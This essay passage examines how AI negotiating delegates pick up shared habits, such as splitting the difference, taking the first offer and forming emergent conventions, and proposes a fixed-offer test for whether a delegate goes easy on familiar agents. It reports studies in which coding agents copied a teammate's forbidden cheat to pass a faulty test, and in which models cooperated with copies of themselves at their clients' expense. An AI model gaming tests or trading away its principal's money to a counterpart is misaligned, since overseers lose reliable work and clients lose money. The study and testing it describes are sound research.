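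Deleting memories can also make a delegate worse at its job. When Fish and colleagues had a single agent set prices for a monopolist, it found the best price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased its plans and insights after every period. When they erased only the insights, it did as well as with all its notes, so a delegate may be able to do without some of them. But Cahyono's results suggest partial deletion will often leave a bad habit in place.

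The restaurants would also find it hard to make their agents forget past deals. They need a ledger of purchases for their accounts, and any agent that can read it can work out who bought from whom. Even without names, the Bell's agent might recognise the only other restaurant in town that sells surplus turbot on a Monday. The owners could instead check a sample of purchases in the ledger against the wholesaler's prices. This would reveal the missing $40 whether the agent had been returning a favour or had never checked prices.

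## Shared habits and the spread of norms among AI delegates

Two restaurants' purchasing agents could overpay each other without exchanging favours or ever having met. If both run on the same model, they may judge the same prices fair, or both tend to take the first reasonable offer. In criminal courts, workgroups developed going rates over years of working together. AI delegates might arrive at similar routines much faster, through common training or by copying other agents.

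A habit that comes from training is neglect, not accommodation, because the delegate would concede just as much to a stranger.

### Similar models, similar prices

In one of the all-Opus markets in Anthropic's Project Deal, the seller's agent asked $75 for the folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. If the seller's agent had opened at $95, the same seemingly even-handed habit would have produced a price of $75. When both delegates split the difference, every extra $2 in one side's opening demand moves $1 to that side's client from the other.

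Opening offers also strongly influenced the outcome when agents bargained over several terms at once. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that the agents could work out what the other side valued, but the final terms depended more on where the bargaining had started.

Shared habits can also leave both clients worse off. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes a game in which two agents draw on one pool of resources, such as wood and stone, for private projects that earn points. They exchange messages and then place their orders at the same time. If the orders exceed the supply, neither gets anything. Each model could find the best joint plan when working alone with all the information, but pairs often missed it, partly because they divided things equally or stuck to an early proposal. When the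 agents' goals conflicted most, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 63.7 percent of the best possible total and pairs of GPT-5 mini earned 68.2 percent, while mixed pairs earned 79.8 percent.

Two copies of a model may still be more likely to reach a deal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that most models reached agreement more often with an opponent from their own series. Together with the resource game, this suggests that same-model pairs may agree easily without reaching particularly good outcomes, though the two tasks were very different.

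Models from different companies may also share habits. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell exactly together. Overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning could explain this. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If many of the questions had surprising answers, independent forecasters would also tend to be wrong together.

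Models differ a great deal in how they spend money. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even within one family, GPT-5.4 was willing to pay about $107 for an extra point in a hotel's review score, and the smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, $500. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found a similar split in bargaining, where GPT-4.1-nano favoured sellers and GPT-4o-mini favoured buyers, whatever the scenario.

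So two delegates will probably share a view of what price is fair only if they run on the same model, not just models from the same developer. This may happen often, since many users will pick one of the few strongest models.

### Taking the first offer

Researchers at Microsoft found one habit in every model they tested. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors. The agents could search, message the businesses' agents and pay for one of the proposals they received. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, minus what the customer paid, if it included every required item and amenity, and nothing otherwise.

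The agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, taking the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent in the contractor market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first every time in some conditions.

Suppose three suitable restaurants charge $24, $21 and $18, and their proposals arrive in random order. An agent that always accepts the first proposal will pay $21 on average, $3 more than an agent that compares all three. This can happen without any disloyalty by the restaurants' agents. Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to mistakes, not bad incentives. The habit would also give restaurants more reason to reply quickly than to cut their prices, so unnecessarily high prices could become normal.

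The agents' instructions in this market were to find the lowest price, though accepting the first offer can be sensible when waiting has serious drawbacks. The habit seems to depend more on when an offer arrives than on its place in a list. The stronger models in the same market chose about equally among businesses listed first, second and third. In Kireyev's hotel experiment, only five of the 28 models picked the first option almost regardless of what it was, and all five were small. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards earlier options among AI shoppers.

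### Weaker agents and larger budgets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured what such weaknesses cost when agents bargain over a price. Nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, took turns as buyer and seller of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. The budget ranged from 20 percent below the wholesale cost to 20 percent above the retail price. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

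Zhu and colleagues used deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline. Weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and received 7 to 14 percent less when they sold to it. A seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price, because the seller still has to pay for the goods. If the goods cost 80 percent of the baseline price, a price 14 percent lower would cut the profit by 70 percent. The two copies are evenly matched but may share a weakness, so the baseline is not the same as a deal between loyal and fully competent delegates.

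Buyers' agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts. The gap between the largest and smallest average discounts was nearly 9 percentage points, although the agents always had instructions to get the lowest possible price. They tended to accept as soon as the price fell within the budget, much as a settlement mill accepts the usual multiple of the medical bills. Part of the gap may arise because a buyer with little money can complete only the cheap deals. But several models sometimes paid more than the retail price when the budget allowed it, often after the seller's agent asked for the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it.

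A high rate of agreement is not a fault in itself. In the supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time, and in theory they should always have agreed. They lost money by taking too long, about three rounds on average compared with 1.25 in theory. After subtracting the cost of delay, they secured 66 percent of the possible gain, when 96 percent was achievable. Because delay shrinks the total gain, both principals can lose.

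### Cooperation in a single meeting

Two similar agents may also deliberately go easy on each other, even if they will never meet again. If an agent believes its counterpart reasons the same way it does, it may cooperate because it expects the counterpart to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent, and then had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

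With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six of the models switched from never cooperating to always cooperating, completing the switch between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of its games at 80 percent similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher levels.

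Kundu and colleagues also propose a theory of this behaviour. Let b be the probability that the other agent would switch strategies if this one did. With the payoffs T, R and P from the repeated game between two lawyers, easing off is stable if

R ≥ bP + (1 − b)T

which rearranges to b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This is the same threshold as the one for δ, the weight on the next case. With those payoffs, a b of one third would sustain cooperation between two agents that meet only once, just as a δ of one third would between two lawyers who expect to meet again.

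This cooperation would benefit the clients if the agents' payoffs matched theirs, but the clients could lose if training had given both agents a preference for easy agreements. Deleting the agents' memories would not help in that case. The agents may also misjudge how alike they are. Models tended to rate themselves as highly similar to another model after reading its reasoning, and Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

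### How a convention forms

Going rates are conventions, and groups of language models can develop conventions without anyone planning them. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each agent picked a name from a list of ten letters. If the two picks matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent saw the results of only its last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

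With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using a single name by about the fifteenth round. The fourth model, which was the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference. For example, copies of Llama 3.1 chose Q and M about equally often when they had no memory, but by the third meeting they chose M 56 percent of the time. The agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, next chose M 85 percent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Small differences like this accumulated until most groups settled on M.

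A developer who tested agents one at a time would miss this bias. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can also amplify or override an individual model's preferences, depending on the number of agents.

A delegate that cares only about closing a deal is much like these agents. Suppose a plumbing job could settle at $400 or $500, both clients would accept either price, and the delegates score the same for either. A group of such delegates could drift towards $500, and every customer would pay $100 more without any agent trying to favour the plumbers. Loyal delegates would disagree about the price. The naming game doesn't allow for that disagreement, so it shows only how a going rate might form among delegates that don't care what the rate is.

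Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name from the established one. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the name. With some models, a company running a small fraction of the agents in a market might therefore be able to shift a convention, but the range is too wide to support a general rule.

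Critics have argued that such results can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model repeats what it learned in training about experiments of this kind. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to this criticism. Leakage could explain why the agents tried to coordinate, but it less easily explains why they favoured M over Q. If the critics are right, the convention would still form, but through shared training instead of interaction.

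### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined whether agents also copy behaviour that, unlike a convention about letters, their instructions forbid. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission automatically labeled as accepted or rejected.

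Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents in teams, 94 percent of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

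Agents seem to treat the accepted label partly as permission. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. It probably stayed that high because the record also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat still used the same trick.

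Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Some of this gap may reflect timing, because agents were not assigned to the two groups. Cheating neighbours were more common in later rounds, when agents had also seen more honest code fail. In a separate experiment, seeing more honest code fail was enough to raise cheating from 0 to 14 percent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

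These agents were teammates with a shared goal, not delegates for opposing clients, and they let down whoever had set the rule. Opposing delegates would have less reason to trust each other's work as a guide. Still, a marketplace might show its agents a log that marks every closed deal as a success, however bad the price. Vaid's results suggest that agents could take such a log as a guide to what is acceptable, but nobody appears to have tested this with bargaining delegates.

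The timing of honest agents' objections also mattered. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 percent cheated if the record had already marked it as accepted.

### The workgroup's features among AI agents

Courtroom workgroups kept their routines going through stable membership, teaching newcomers, sanctions and, in many accounts, heavy caseloads. The table compares these with the two ways AI agents can acquire a habit.

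| Feature of the workgroup | Common training | Interaction between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stable membership | Copies behave alike at their first meeting | Random partners can form a convention if they keep some record |
| Socialisation | Takes place before anyone uses the agent | Agents copy what they see others do, especially if it was accepted |
| Sanctions | None needed | A mismatch costs points and failing code gets a "rejected" label, but no agent punishes another |
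| Workload | Agents take the first offer even when they have time to wait | Too much material can lead to worse choices |

The socialisation of new lawyers has the closest counterpart among AI agents. Connecticut's new defence lawyers took months to learn how the court treated typical cases, while Vaid's agents changed their behaviour after reading one file. Lawyers keep what they learn, but the agents mostly did not pass the change on to their successors. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

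Agents that share a model can predict each other without any history, which partly substitutes for the stable membership of a courtroom workgroup. Long partnerships can still entrench a bad routine. In the resource game, when goals were fully compatible, pairs of Qwen agents that had missed the best plan repeated their plan in 61 percent of cases if the partners stayed together, and in 21 percent if one agent's memory was wiped after each round. Those figures come from only 75 cases, and the other two models did not show the same reversal.

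The resemblance between courtroom workgroups and AI agents is only an analogy when it comes to sanctions. Prosecutors in Connecticut refused to share information with lawyers who filed too many motions. In the naming game, a mismatch penalized both agents equally, including the one that had followed the convention. Language models can retaliate, as they do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but these habits formed without retaliation.

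The comparison with lawyers' workloads is also only an analogy. A defender with forty clients has less time for each, whereas a company can run a separate copy of an AI delegate for each client. The nearest equivalent is too much information in a single case, which giving the agent fewer clients would not fix. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

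### A test with fixed offers

To tell a general bias from accommodation, a researcher can keep the other side's offers the same and change only who appears to be making them.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the method for testing accommodation. It put 13 AI agents through the same 1,800 simulated negotiations against a program with fixed rules and a hidden price limit, so that differences in the results came from the agents. But that program reacts to what the agent does, and a test for accommodation needs a stricter script that gives the same prices in the same order whatever the delegate says.

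Suppose a delegate is buying a van for a client. The seller's program starts at $10,000 and drops its price by $200 each round until it reaches its final offer of $9,000. The client loses nothing by waiting, so a loyal and competent delegate would pay $9,000. A researcher tells the delegate that the seller's agent is either a stranger or a regular partner, and either a different model or a copy of the delegate. Several models also reword the scripted offers, in case the delegate recognises a counterpart by its style. The average prices below are invented.

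| Seller's agent | Delegate A | Delegate B | Delegate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, different model | $9,400 | $9,000 | $9,200 |
| Stranger, same model | $9,400 | $9,000 | $9,400 |
| Regular partner, different model | $9,400 | $9,300 | $9,200 |
| Regular partner, same model | $9,400 | $9,300 | $9,400 |

Delegate A overpays everyone by $400, which points to a bias. Delegate B is perfectly competent with strangers but gives regular partners $300 of the client's money. Delegate C overpays everyone by $200 and gives copies of itself another $200. In general,

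client's loss = (price paid to an unrelated stranger − loyal price) + (price paid to this counterpart − price paid to an unrelated stranger)

where the first bracket measures bias and the second measures accommodation. To find out whether delegate A's bias is shared, the researcher would run the same script with delegates built on other models and see whether they also stop at about $9,400.

The label could affect the result. Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models often changed their contributions to a common fund when told they were playing against themselves, though by at most 4 points in the two-player games. The test therefore needs a control that gives the delegate an equally long but irrelevant sentence about the seller's agent, such as where its office is.

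A delegate loyal to its client might also pay a regular partner slightly more now to get better prices later. The instructions should therefore state that a contract already fixes the price of every later deal, so goodwill can't save the client money. An accommodating delegate could still hope for other favours, such as a quick agreement next time.

If prices vary between runs with a standard deviation of $300, about 140 negotiations per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a $100 difference at the 5 percent significance level. A company could run this test cheaply before letting a delegate spend anyone's money, whereas a court could not repeatedly try the same case with a different prosecutor.

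The script can't return a favour, so the test measures how willing one delegate is to accommodate a partner, not whether two delegates would make a habit of accommodating each other. If delegate B gives way to regular partners, the next step would be to let it bargain with a live counterpart over the same vans and see whether the $300 grows or disappears as they make more deals.
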